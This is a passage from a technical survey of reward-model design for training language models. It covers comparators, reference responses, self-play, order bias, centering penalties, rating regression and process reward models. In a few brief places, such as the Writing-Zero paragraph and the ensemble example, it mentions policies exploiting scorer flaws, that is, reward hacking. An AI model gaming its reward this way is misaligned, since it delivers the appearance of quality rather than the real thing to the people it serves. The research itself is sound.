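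In their experiment on a smaller model, however, the value function that took the reference as input did better in five of six categories. It scored 39.5 against 36.8 in reasoning, 36.4 against 34.0 in math, and 18.9 against 15.8 in coding. It scored slightly lower only in instruction following, at 38.0 against 38.4.

Robotics researchers often use this arrangement, which they call an asymmetric actor-critic. In a simulator, the value function can receive the exact position of every object while the policy receives only camera images. This works for the same reason that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt works. Given the prompt, the tokens so far and the reference, the baseline is the same whichever token the policy samples next, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. This is true for each reference, so it is also true on average over references. However,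 the reference must carry no information about the next token beyond what is in the prompt and the earlier tokens. A reference chosen before the policy writes its response meets this condition. If the developer picks the stored reference most similar to the finished response, the choice depends on the sampled tokens, and the baseline can bias the gradient.

An example shows how the extra information helps. Suppose the policy writes summary A or summary B with equal probability, and the reference is equally likely to be careless or excellent.

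| Summary | Reference | Win probability | Advantage, baseline without the reference | Advantage, baseline with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careless | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.1 |
| B | Careless | 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.1 |
| A | Excellent | 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.1 |
| B | Excellent | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

The best single baseline for both references is the overall mean of 0.55, but if the baseline can depend on the reference, the best values are 0.8 for the careless one and 0.3 for the excellent one. Averaged over the two references, summary A's advantage is +0.1 and B's is −0.1 with either kind of baseline, so the expected update is the same. Using a separate baseline for each reference removes the noise that comes from encouraging both summaries when the reference is careless and discouraging both when it is excellent.

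PPO can also use the value function as more than a baseline. If λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so errors in the value function add noise but no bias. Pairwise-RL uses λ = 0.95, so the value function's prediction after the next token partly replaces the final reward. That prediction depends on the sampled token, so its errors can bias the update, whether or not the value function sees the reference.

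The value function's prediction still causes no bias if it equals the average chance of beating y* when the policy finishes the response without being given y*. The value function learns this average from the policy's own samples, which were all generated without the reference. Xu and colleagues worry about a mismatch with the tokens a policy would choose if it were given the reference, but training involves no such policy. The value function must, however, receive everything the policy receives as well as the reference, because from the reference alone it could not estimate whether the last token had helped. In Pairwise-RL its input is the prompt, the reference and the response so far, which is enough.

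The better results with the reference therefore agree with the mathematics, but they are weak evidence for it, because the way the value function without the reference was trained also put it at a disadvantage. The team first fitted a scorer so that its score for y minus its score for y* matched the comparator's reward. According to the paper's equations, the value function then learned from the scorer's output for y alone. An offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so the value function could learn an arbitrary offset that the comparator's reward doesn't contain. The fit is also impossible for identical responses, where the score difference is 0 and the comparator's reward is 0.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse results to this fitting step. A fairer test would train a value function without the reference directly on the comparator's rewards.

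### How good should the reference be?

The reference that Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth" is a response from the policy's own starting model. They sampled n responses to each prompt and kept the one that a scorer ranked highest. The pipeline therefore still uses a scorer, but only for best-of-n, where the prompt offset doesn't affect the ranking because all n responses share it. They trained the smaller policy with references of different quality.

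| Reference response | Overall result |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

The researchers say performance rises because a better reference leaves the policy more room to improve, and declines after n = 30 because the scorer's highest scores become less trustworthy as n grows. The decline is only 0.5 points, about half the gap between a random sample and the worst of five, so it could easily be chance. The improvement was also uneven, with reasoning rising from 37.4 to 43.3 between one random sample and the best of 30, while coding fell from 18.6 to 17.3.

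Surprisingly, the worst of five samples made a better reference than a random one. The researchers attribute this to stability. A random sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, while the worst of five is more consistently poor, so beating it means something more similar across prompts.

This could matter even when the value function sees the reference, because a win probability, like the reward in Preference As Reward, changes little once a response is much better or worse than the reference. Two responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0 differ by 0.245 in win probability against a reference that scores 0.5, but by only 0.029 against one that scores −3. A baseline cannot restore the lost difference. Prompts whose references are about as good as the policy's responses would therefore get about eight times as much weight as prompts with very poor references.

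A reference that suits the policy at the start of training may be too easy to beat later. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared a fixed opponent with self-play, in which the policy competes against a recent copy of itself. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to give safer answers, using a comparator as the reward. In self-play, they replaced the opponent with the current policy after each third of the prompts. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

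| Training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, after one third of the prompts | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Self-play, after two thirds | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Self-play, after all prompts | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| No self-play, after all prompts | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

Without self-play, the policy did worse after training on all the prompts than the self-play policy did after a third of them. But when a separate model measured how harmful the responses were, the policy without self-play roughly matched the first round of self-play. The researchers conclude that a policy trained with a comparator can overfit to its opponent, much as a policy can overfit to a scorer. However, their self-play also replaces the model from which the KL penalty measures distance, so the policy can move further from its starting point. In another test, keeping that model fixed made the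 results clearly worse. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the weaker limit on how far the policy can move rather than from the new opponents.

### Comparing responses within a group

A developer who already samples several responses per prompt can compare them with each other and needs no stored reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this with a language model as the judge. In the first, the judge compares every pair of responses, and each response's reward is its average result. In the second, which takes fewer judge calls, the judge compares one randomly chosen response, the pivot, with each of the others. The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

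| Method | Calls for n responses | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response alone | n | 8 | 16 |
| Comparing with a pivot from the group | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| Comparing with a fixed reference | 2n | 16 | 32 |
| Comparing all pairs | n(n − 1) | 56 | 240 |

Using a pivot cuts the number of judge calls by three quarters in a group of eight, but the rewards then depend on which response is the pivot. If the reward is the Bradley-Terry win probability and the judge compares all pairs, the four summaries with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 get advantages of +0.28, 0, 0 and −0.28. With the weakest summary as the pivot, the advantages are +0.24, +0.09, +0.09 and −0.42, and with the strongest, they are +0.42, −0.09, −0.09 and −0.24. The order stays correct, but the random choice of pivot determines whether the update encourages or discourages the two average summaries. These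 errors largely cancel over many prompts.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) also takes its temporary reference from the group. It trains a policy for creative writing with a comparator that generates its own criteria, then scores each of two texts from 0 to 10. The paper reports that this policy improved steadily and resisted reward hacking much better than a policy trained with a scorer. As in Pairwise-RL, the two policies differ in several ways, so the comparison by itself doesn't show which difference made the comparator's policy more resistant to reward hacking.

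Aggarwal and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as both the policy and the judge in experiments on open-ended requests. The judge compared pairs from groups of eight responses to 1,000 prompts. When the policy answered without reasoning first, this training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.8% to 41.4%. Policies trained with two public 8-billion-parameter scorers reached 37.7% and 34.9%. When the policy did reason first, training with the judge beat training with the better scorer by only 0.9 points, 43.9% to 43.0%. On creative writing in that setting, one of the scorers produced a slightly better policy than the judge did, 15.8% to 14.7%.

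These results don't isolate the value of comparing, because the judge writes out its reasoning before deciding and the scorers do not. When the same small model judged each math solution alone, the resulting policy averaged 38.8% on five competitions, against 36.1% with the best of three scorers. So reasoning before judging seems to help even without a second response.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested having the judge score responses singly, in pairs and in longer lists. On hard prompts, the policy's win rate rose with the number of judgments, but in the other categories it improved little beyond pairs. A developer with limited compute could therefore start with pairs and use longer lists only for hard prompts.

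*Pref-GRPO* applies the all-pairs method to image generation and uses each image's win rate within its group as the reward. The paper's reasons are that choosing the better of two similar images is more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score, and that a win rate discards the size of score gaps, which often reflects the scorer's biases. For example, one popular scorer led policies to produce images with oversaturated colors.

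Win rates don't remove the problem of equally good responses, though. If a judge must pick a winner every time and ranks eight images consistently, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with a standard deviation of 0.33, whether the images differ a lot or barely. If the judge guesses at random, the standard deviation is still about 0.19, and dividing by it gives the guesses as much weight as real judgments.

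*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by counting only confident wins. The system generates videos of rare traffic situations, such as a car spinning out of control, for which no real footage exists. It generates 16 videos for each situation, and a comparator judges the vehicles in all 120 pairs. A win counts toward a video's reward only if the comparator's probability exceeds 0.85. Comparing all pairs need not take much compute, because a large network extracts features from each image once and only a small network processes the pairs.

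Rewards based on comparisons within a group make training harder to monitor. Whenever one response wins, another loses, so if the comparator is symmetric and no wins are left out, the average win rate is 0.5 in every group throughout training. The reward curve therefore stays flat whether the policy is improving or collapsing. Developers who use such rewards should also compare the policy's responses with a fixed set of references from time to time.

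### Preferences that no scorer can represent

A comparator can also represent preferences that do not fit any set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators judge a brief answer A, a thorough answer B and a warm answer C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

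To match these proportions, a Bradley-Terry scorer would need

r(A) − r(B) = ln 2, r(B) − r(C) = ln 2 and r(C) − r(A) = ln 2.

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 2.08, so no such scores exist. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scorer gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the annotators never compared A with C, the scorer would fit the other two pairs perfectly but predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

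A comparator can learn that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, but these probabilities don't determine which response the policy should write. If the reference is B, the policy learns to write A. If the developer then makes A the reference, the policy switches to C, and when C becomes the reference, it switches to B. Each new policy usually beats the previous one, but after three rounds the policy writes the response that was the original reference.

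Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the problem as a game. Two policies each write a response, and the comparator's probability determines their payoffs. The goal is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

π* = the π₁ that maximizes the minimum over π₂ of P(π₁ beats π₂).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the example, π* writes each of the three answers a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent. A policy that always writes A wins only a third of the time against one that always writes C. A policy that writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, wins 46% of the time against that same opponent. If preferences do follow a set of scores and there is no KL penalty, the equilibrium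 is to always write the response with the highest score.

Two policies that learn by playing each other can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Wang, Ma and colleagues explain that with one earlier self-play method, only the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium, so a developer would have to store many old models and draw on all of them. The method of Munos and colleagues avoids this by training the current policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model. But it finds the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty, and Wang, Ma and colleagues object that this equilibrium does not reflect people's true preferences.

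Their own method solves a series of such games. Each new game penalizes distance from the solution of the last one instead of from the original starting model. They prove that the solutions approach the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, and that the current policy converges to it without averaging earlier models. In practice, they replace the opponent and the model used for the penalty at fixed intervals, without checking that the policy has solved the current game.

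Their objection to the penalty assumes that the comparator is right about everything the policy might write. A learned comparator makes mistakes, and the penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model, among responses that the comparator can judge. The experiments also don't show that cyclic preferences were the problem. Fresh opponents could help just as much if people's preferences followed a simple ranking, because a policy that nearly always beats its opponent learns little from each comparison. Four rounds of self-play raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average score on six benchmarks of general ability only from 33.2 to 34.0.

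### Order effects and cost

Swapping the order of the two responses can also change which one a comparator prefers. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having three general models judge pairs of images from a public benchmark in both orders.

| Model | Accuracy over both orders | Different winner after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
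| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

The largest model had the smallest error rates, but the 9-billion-parameter model picked a different winner 54.7% of the time when the order was swapped. Tossing a coin for each verdict would do so only half of the time. This model was close to guessing on these pairs and had no special training as a comparator, so the figure is weak evidence about a comparator like the one in Pairwise-RL. However, its accuracy was almost the same in both orders, at 51.3% and 51.5%, even though it often changed its choice. The nearly equal accuracies of the Pairwise-RL comparator on its first test set therefore don't prove that it chose the same winners in both orders.

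When the two verdicts on a pair disagree, one is right and one is wrong, so the pair counts as exactly 50% accurate. With these pairs excluded, the remaining verdicts were right about 71% of the time for both Qwen3-VL-8B and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only 53% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B. A developer can therefore get useful verdicts from some unreliable comparators by treating every inconsistent pair as a tie. With Qwen3-VL-8B, however, 44% of the pairs would then provide no information and still require two calls each.

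If the comparator returns probabilities, the result also depends on how the two orders are combined. Suppose the better response should win with probability 0.731, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, and the comparator adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. It then gives the better response a probability of 0.881 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Averaging the probabilities, as Pairwise-RL does, gives 0.690, while averaging the log-odds recovers 0.731. Zhang and colleagues build log-odds averaging into their comparator, so swapping two images always turns a probability p into 1 − p, although the verdicts can still be wrong.

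Bai and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be used to train the reward model but not to score the policy's samples. They note that the compute needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the group size, and that methods requiring less compute make a sample's reward depend on which other sample it is compared with. They trained some of their image generators with groups of 24. Comparing all pairs in a group that size would take 276 comparisons per prompt, or 552 if each pair were judged in both orders, while scoring the images separately takes 24 scores.

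An alternative is to train the scorer on pairs but have it evaluate the preferred and rejected images separately, eight times each. An evaluation of the preferred image is rewarded if its score exceeds the rejected image's average by a set margin, and an evaluation of the rejected image is rewarded if its score falls below the preferred image's average by that margin. A gap larger than the margin adds no reward, so the scorer has no incentive to keep widening it. On image generation, this training raised the scorer's accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9%, not counting ties. The scorer's weakness is that it often gives both images the same score. It did so in 56.6% of pairs before training and in 20.7% afterward.

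The choice between a scorer and a comparator therefore depends partly on how the policy samples. When groups are small and the responses are similar, a scorer's ties do more harm to training, and comparisons take a manageable amount of compute. With large groups, that compute may be better used to sample more responses. In either case, before training starts, a developer can have the comparator judge a few hundred pairs of the policy's own responses in both orders and count how often the winner changes.

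## Training a score that has an absolute meaning

Some tasks require judging a single response on its own. A developer of a customer service chatbot needs a way to tell whether the chatbot's best answer is good enough to send or a person should take over. A developer who samples answers until one is acceptable needs to know when to stop, and one who filters a data set with a fixed cutoff needs a score of 1 to mean the same thing on every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot set the zero point for such a score, so setting it requires other information.

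### Centering penalties

The cheapest way to fix the zero point is to add a term to the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues did this in 2023 with a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + η · [r(y⁺) + r(y⁻)]²,

where η is a small number that sets the strength of the penalty. The first term depends only on the gap between the scores and the second only on their sum, so the penalty can bring the sum to zero without changing the gap. A pair with a gap of 1 ends up at 0.5 and −0.5, whatever the prompt.

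The penalty removes the ambiguity but adds no information about quality. It would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other response, and it treats two excellent answers like two terrible ones. If annotators compare many responses to a prompt, zero falls at the average of those responses, so a score of 1 means one unit better than the average response the developer collected for that prompt. A strong penalty could make a filter worse, as centering did in the HelpSteer tests, because it pushes prompts towards the same average score.

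Hong and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty to the sum of all scores in a training batch. A batch with scores of 2 and 1 on one prompt and −1 and −2 on another incurs no penalty, although the prompts' averages differ by 3 points. Across many random batches the differences do matter a little. If s is the sum of the two scores in a pair and each batch holds B pairs, the average squared total is

B · Var(s) + B² · mean(s)².

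With 64 pairs per batch, the penalty therefore weights the overall average 64 times as heavily as the differences between pairs. It mostly fixes one constant for the whole data set and only weakly constrains the prompt offsets.

### Why ensembles need a common zero

An arbitrary convention is still useful when several scorers have to share it. Developers sometimes train an ensemble, which is a set of scorers with different random starting weights, and take the lowest score for each response. A response that exploits a flaw in one scorer should then get a low score from another.

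| Response | First scorer | Second scorer | Lower score | Second scorer with an offset of 6 | Lower score with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Misleading | 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

The good response wins without the offset, but adding the offset means the second scorer never gives the lower score, so the ensemble is no better than the first scorer alone and the misleading response wins. The offset also makes disagreement between the scorers unreliable as a warning sign. The scorers originally differ by 0, 0 and 5 points on the three responses, which correctly flags the misleading one. With the offset they differ by 6, 6 and 1, so the misleading response looks the most trustworthy.

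A centering penalty during training would bring the two scorers' zero points close together, at least on prompts like those in the training data. If the scorers are already trained, a developer can subtract each scorer's score for a shared reference response from its score for the response being judged, then take the minimum of the two differences. Neither method makes the combined score a measure of absolute quality.

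### Regression on ratings

Ratings of single responses contain information about the zero point. A regression scorer learns to minimize the squared difference between its score and the human rating, so the rating guidelines set the score's zero and unit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators, usually three to five per pair, first rated each response, scoring helpfulness from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

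The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had the same rating, the annotators had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the rating scale was too coarse to show.

The researchers trained scorers from Llama 3.1 70B and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. In the weighted version of Bradley-Terry training, they multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference.

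| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry on pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Regression and weighted Bradley-Terry training performed about equally well, since a 0.3-point gap is well within chance on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Combining them helped, but only with the new preference labels. When the researchers derived the pairs from the ratings instead, the second stage did not improve the result, which suggests that the improvement came from extra information in the comparisons. They raised the result to 94.1 by extrapolating the change in the network's weights from the first stage to the second. This was the best of more than 140 models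 on the benchmark's leaderboard on October 1, 2024. They also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so all the figures are probably a little too high.

The winning model's scores had lost their absolute meaning, which RewardBench doesn't measure because it tests only pairs. On the benchmark's responses, scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one. Regression had taught the model a scale from 0 to 4, but the Bradley-Terry loss in the second stage did nothing to preserve it. Putting the regression stage last should restore the scale, but it produced a less accurate model than regression alone. The researchers attribute this to very large errors at the start of that stage, when a model with scores between about −35 and 5 had to predict ratings between 0 and 4. A developer who needs both a cutoff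 and the best possible ranking could use the regression scorer for the cutoff and the combined one for ranking.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression scorers for filtering data by a threshold and Bradley-Terry scorers for training policies. They write that a Bradley-Terry scorer can filter only by comparing responses to the same prompt. They are right about what the training guarantees, but in the HelpSteer tests some scorers trained on comparisons selected responses across prompts almost as well as those trained on ratings.

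Regression has its own weaknesses. Strict and lenient raters use the scale differently, and squared error teaches the scorer to predict an average when the right score is uncertain. A score of 2 can therefore mean a middling answer, or one that is equally likely to deserve a 4 or a 0. In this study, regression training also took 24 hours on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 8 hours for Bradley-Terry training.

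The annotators also had the option "Neither response is valid," for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The researchers excluded the "neither" judgments from training, although this was the only choice in the comparison task that could show that both responses had failed.

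### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train on such rejections. They adapt the "outside option" from economic models of choice, in which a shopper comparing products may also buy nothing. Here the outside option is to reject every response, and it sets a score of zero as the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

Suppose an annotator's impression of response i is its true score plus random noise. Rejecting everything is worth C(x) plus noise, where C(x) is the standard that annotators apply to prompt x. The annotator picks the option with the highest total. Let rᵢ be the response's true score minus C(x), so that rejection has a score of 0. The model assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The probability density for option i having the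 total t while every other option has a lower total is then

e^(rᵢ) · e^(−t) · exp(−S · e^(−t)), where S = 1 + Σ e^(rⱼ)

and the sum runs over all the responses shown. Integrating over t gives

P(choose i) = e^(rᵢ) / S and P(reject all) = 1 / S.

With two responses and no option to reject, the same steps lead back to the Bradley-Terry model. With the option, dividing one probability by the other gives

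rᵢ = ln[P(choose i) / P(reject all)].

The score is therefore zero when annotators choose the response as often as they reject everything. The table shows two prompts on which response A scores 1 point higher than response B.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | −2 |
| Score of B | 0 | −3 |
| Annotator chooses A | 57.6% | 11.4% |
| Annotator chooses B | 21.2% | 4.2% |
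| Annotator rejects both | 21.2% | 84.4% |
| A's share of the choices between A and B | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Ordinary comparisons would provide only the last row, which is the same for both prompts. The rejections show that A is acceptable on the easy prompt and unacceptable on the hard one. During training, each rejection lowers the scores of all the responses shown, and each choice raises their total. The scores settle where the predicted rejection rate matches the observed one.

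Two responses that score zero may not be equally good, because C(x) can differ between prompts. For example, annotators may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. A zero point that varies this way is suitable for deciding whether a chatbot should send an answer, but it may not suit a developer who wants the best responses in a data set.

The choice of which responses annotators see can also distort the zero point. If the developer shows response A twice on the easy prompt, the formula lowers the predicted rejection rate from 21.2% to 13.4%, even though the annotator has nothing new to choose from. Annotators would probably reject as often as before, so training would push the scores too low. Near-duplicates, which a policy often produces, cause the same problem.

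Developers should also be careful about rebalancing the data, because it shifts every score. Suppose annotators reject every response in 10% of cases and the developer resamples the data until these cases make up half. Every score then falls by ln 9, or 2.20 points, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from econometrics. Many acceptable responses get negative scores as a result. Rho and Lee advise against any rebalancing, but the shift is a known constant, so a developer who has already rebalanced could add it back.

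### Deciding when to stop sampling

Rho and Lee use the score to divide best-of-n into rounds. With a budget of 32 responses, the system might generate 16 and check whether the best one's score exceeds a cutoff. If it does, the system returns that response. Otherwise, it generates the other 16 and checks again. If no response passes, the system can decline to answer.

A cutoff of zero is too lenient for this purpose, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that the scorer has overestimated. To correct for this, Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where the policy almost never produces an acceptable response. If F(z) is the share of these scores at or below z, the cutoff τ for n responses solves

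F(τ)ⁿ = F(0).

For example, if 98% of responses to hard prompts score below a cutoff of zero, a single response has a 2% chance of passing. For the best of 16 to have the same chance, the cutoff must rise to a score that only about 1 in 800 such responses exceeds.

They tested this with a small language model that continued movie reviews, where a continuation was acceptable if its sentiment was positive. A sentiment classifier with random noise added simulated the annotators. In plain best-of-n with a cutoff of zero, the number of bad responses accepted rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The table compares three ways of using the budget of 32 samples.

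| Method | Bad responses accepted | Share of bad responses accepted | Share of good responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 at once, cutoff 0 | 210 | 54% | 95.4% |
| Two rounds of 16, cutoff 0 | 225 | 54% | 95.4% |
| Two rounds of 16, raised cutoffs | 63 | 16% | 65.7% |

Raising the cutoffs prevented 70% of the bad acceptances, but it also reduced the number of good responses accepted from 1,539 to 1,053. The system withheld about three good responses for every bad one it stopped. That may be worthwhile when a person can take over, but not when the user would get no answer. Keeping the cutoff at zero saved time instead, averaging 6.16 seconds per prompt compared with 7.98.

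The experiment says little about the outside option itself. All three methods use the same scorer, so the table shows the effect of the cutoff and of stopping early. It doesn't show whether this scorer is better than one trained on ratings, or than a Bradley-Terry scorer with a carefully chosen cutoff. The simulated annotators also followed the model's assumptions exactly, which real ones will not. (The paper mentions 1,000 test prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000.)

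### A single-response judge trained on pairs

Many developers need to judge single responses but have only comparisons to train on. Jian and colleagues designed PaTaRM for this case. This language model reads one response, writes evaluation criteria suited to the request, and uses them to give the response a score of up to 10. Its instructions describe what the scores mean. For a general chat request, 8 to 10 means a full and accurate answer with helpful extra detail, and 0 to 2 means an answer that is off-topic or incomplete.

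The model first learns to imitate judgments written by a larger model, then trains with reinforcement learning. As with the image scorer of Bai and colleagues, each evaluation of a response earns a reward if its score falls on the correct side of the other response's average score. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. With a constant reward of 1.3, the 8-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed late in training.

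These rewards depend only on score differences, so, like the Bradley-Terry loss, they don't determine the zero point. That point depends instead on the wording of the criteria, the limits of the scale and what the language model had already learned about what an 8 means. The result is probably better than an ordinary scorer's accidental offset, but only a test against human ratings can show by how much.

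One of the paper's examples shows how the standard can shift. A user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. PaTaRM gives 8.3 to a response that suggests soaking it in vinegar and 4.8 to one that suggests scrubbing it with a brush. The order is right, but PaTaRMrates the two responses on different criteria. It adds criteria for simplicity and safety when scoring the first, and for simplicity, safety and comprehensiveness when scoring the second.

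Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry scorers on the same data. The table includes RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses to test whether a reward model's scores depend on more than style.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
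| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The Bradley-Terry scorers did better on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench the 8B scorer did no better than the untrained model. The Bradley-Terry scorer barely improved on random choice in the earlier best-of-8 test with a small model's responses to open-ended requests, while PaTaRM raised the win rate to 20.0%. With responses from the stronger GPT-4o mini, the two 8B reward models both had a win rate of 59.9%. PaTaRM writes out its reasoning before it gives a score and the scorers don't, so the reasoning may explain much of its lead. It also makes each training step 25% to 39% longer. None of these tests compares scores across prompts.

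### When differences teach more than values

A developer who has ratings may still do better to discard their absolute level. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares regression on rating values with regression on the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. It assumes that the average rating of response y to prompt x is f(x, y) + b(x). The scorer can represent f, but it may not be able to represent b, a disturbance that shifts the ratings of all responses to a prompt by the same amount.

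Suppose a scorer sees only how many examples an answer contains. On one prompt, answers with 0 and 1 examples are rated 4 and 5. On another prompt, perhaps one with stricter raters, answers with 3 and 4 examples are rated 1 and 2. Each extra example adds a point on both prompts, but a straight line fitted to all four ratings falls by 0.8 points per example. Regression on values therefore ranks the worse answer higher on both prompts. Regression on differences between answers to the same prompt recovers the correct slope of +1, because the prompt-dependent term b(x) cancels.

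Lee and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when the scorer comes from a finite set of candidate functions. Unlike the error bound for regression on differences, the bound for regression on values contains a term for whatever part of the ratings the scorer cannot represent, and more data do not remove that term. Upper bounds alone don't show that one method does worse than the other, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which, with enough prompts, regression on differences almost always finds the best choice while regression on values still chooses badly.

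For scorers that are weighted sums of features, neither regression on values nor regression on differences is always better. Subtracting removes the bias from b(x), but it also discards information when the absolute values are reliable. If 98% of the responses to each prompt share some feature, only about 4% of random pairs differ in it. Regression on differences then has few pairs to learn the feature's value from, so its estimate varies more from sample to sample. Regression on values can also learn from differences between responses to different prompts. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses each, regression on values made better choices whenever there was no disturbance. When so few pairs differed in the feature, regression on differences became the better method as the disturbance grew.

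The researchers also trained simple scorers on a language model's internal representations of its responses, using ratings from public reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, scorers trained by regression on differences picked better responses for all three reward models. With 512, the gap between their picks and the best possible ones was 10% to 24% smaller. Human data sets such as HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have far fewer rated responses per prompt, so the advantage matters most when the ratings come from a model.

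The theory covers squared error on numerical ratings, and Lee and colleagues leave Bradley-Terry training to future work. They also measure success by the choice among responses to one prompt. The result is therefore a reason to avoid absolute training when the task doesn't need it, but it doesn't help with accepting or rejecting a single response.

### Pairwise training for a yes-or-no verdict

Reward models that check reasoning are a harder test because they must judge whether each step of a solution is correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these models accept too many wrong steps. One cause is training data in which most steps are correct. In a common data set of math solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

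Their method, PRISM, starts from a model that already classifies steps as correct or incorrect and trains it further on pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. To get more pairs, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as incorrect next steps at the earlier point. For example, a statement of an equation's roots may be true but is premature if the equation hasn't been simplified yet. They also ordered the training from easy pairs to difficult ones.

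| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Further training on single steps, with the extra data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Further training on pairs, without the extra data | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra data helped little when the model learned from single steps, so training on pairs seems to matter. Part of the change comes from PRISM being stricter, since it also rejects three times as many correct steps. But the average of the two error rates fell from 36.8% to 29.9%, and PRISM had a better trade-off across cutoffs.

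Pairwise training could improve an absolute verdict here because the labels were already absolute. The original classifier had learned a zero point from steps marked correct or incorrect, and PRISM built its pairs from the same kind of marks. The Bradley-Terry loss does not keep the cutoff fixed, so a developer should set it again on labeled steps after training.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a checker only accepts or rejects, and best-of-n chooses at random among the accepted answers. If 30% of answers are correct and the checker accepts all of them along with half of the wrong ones, the chosen answer is correct at most 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 46% of the time, however large n is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a checker never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only slows progress towards perfect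 accuracy. The checker in the example does accept wrong answers, so if it also rejected a fifth of the correct ones, the limit would fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35) = 41%.

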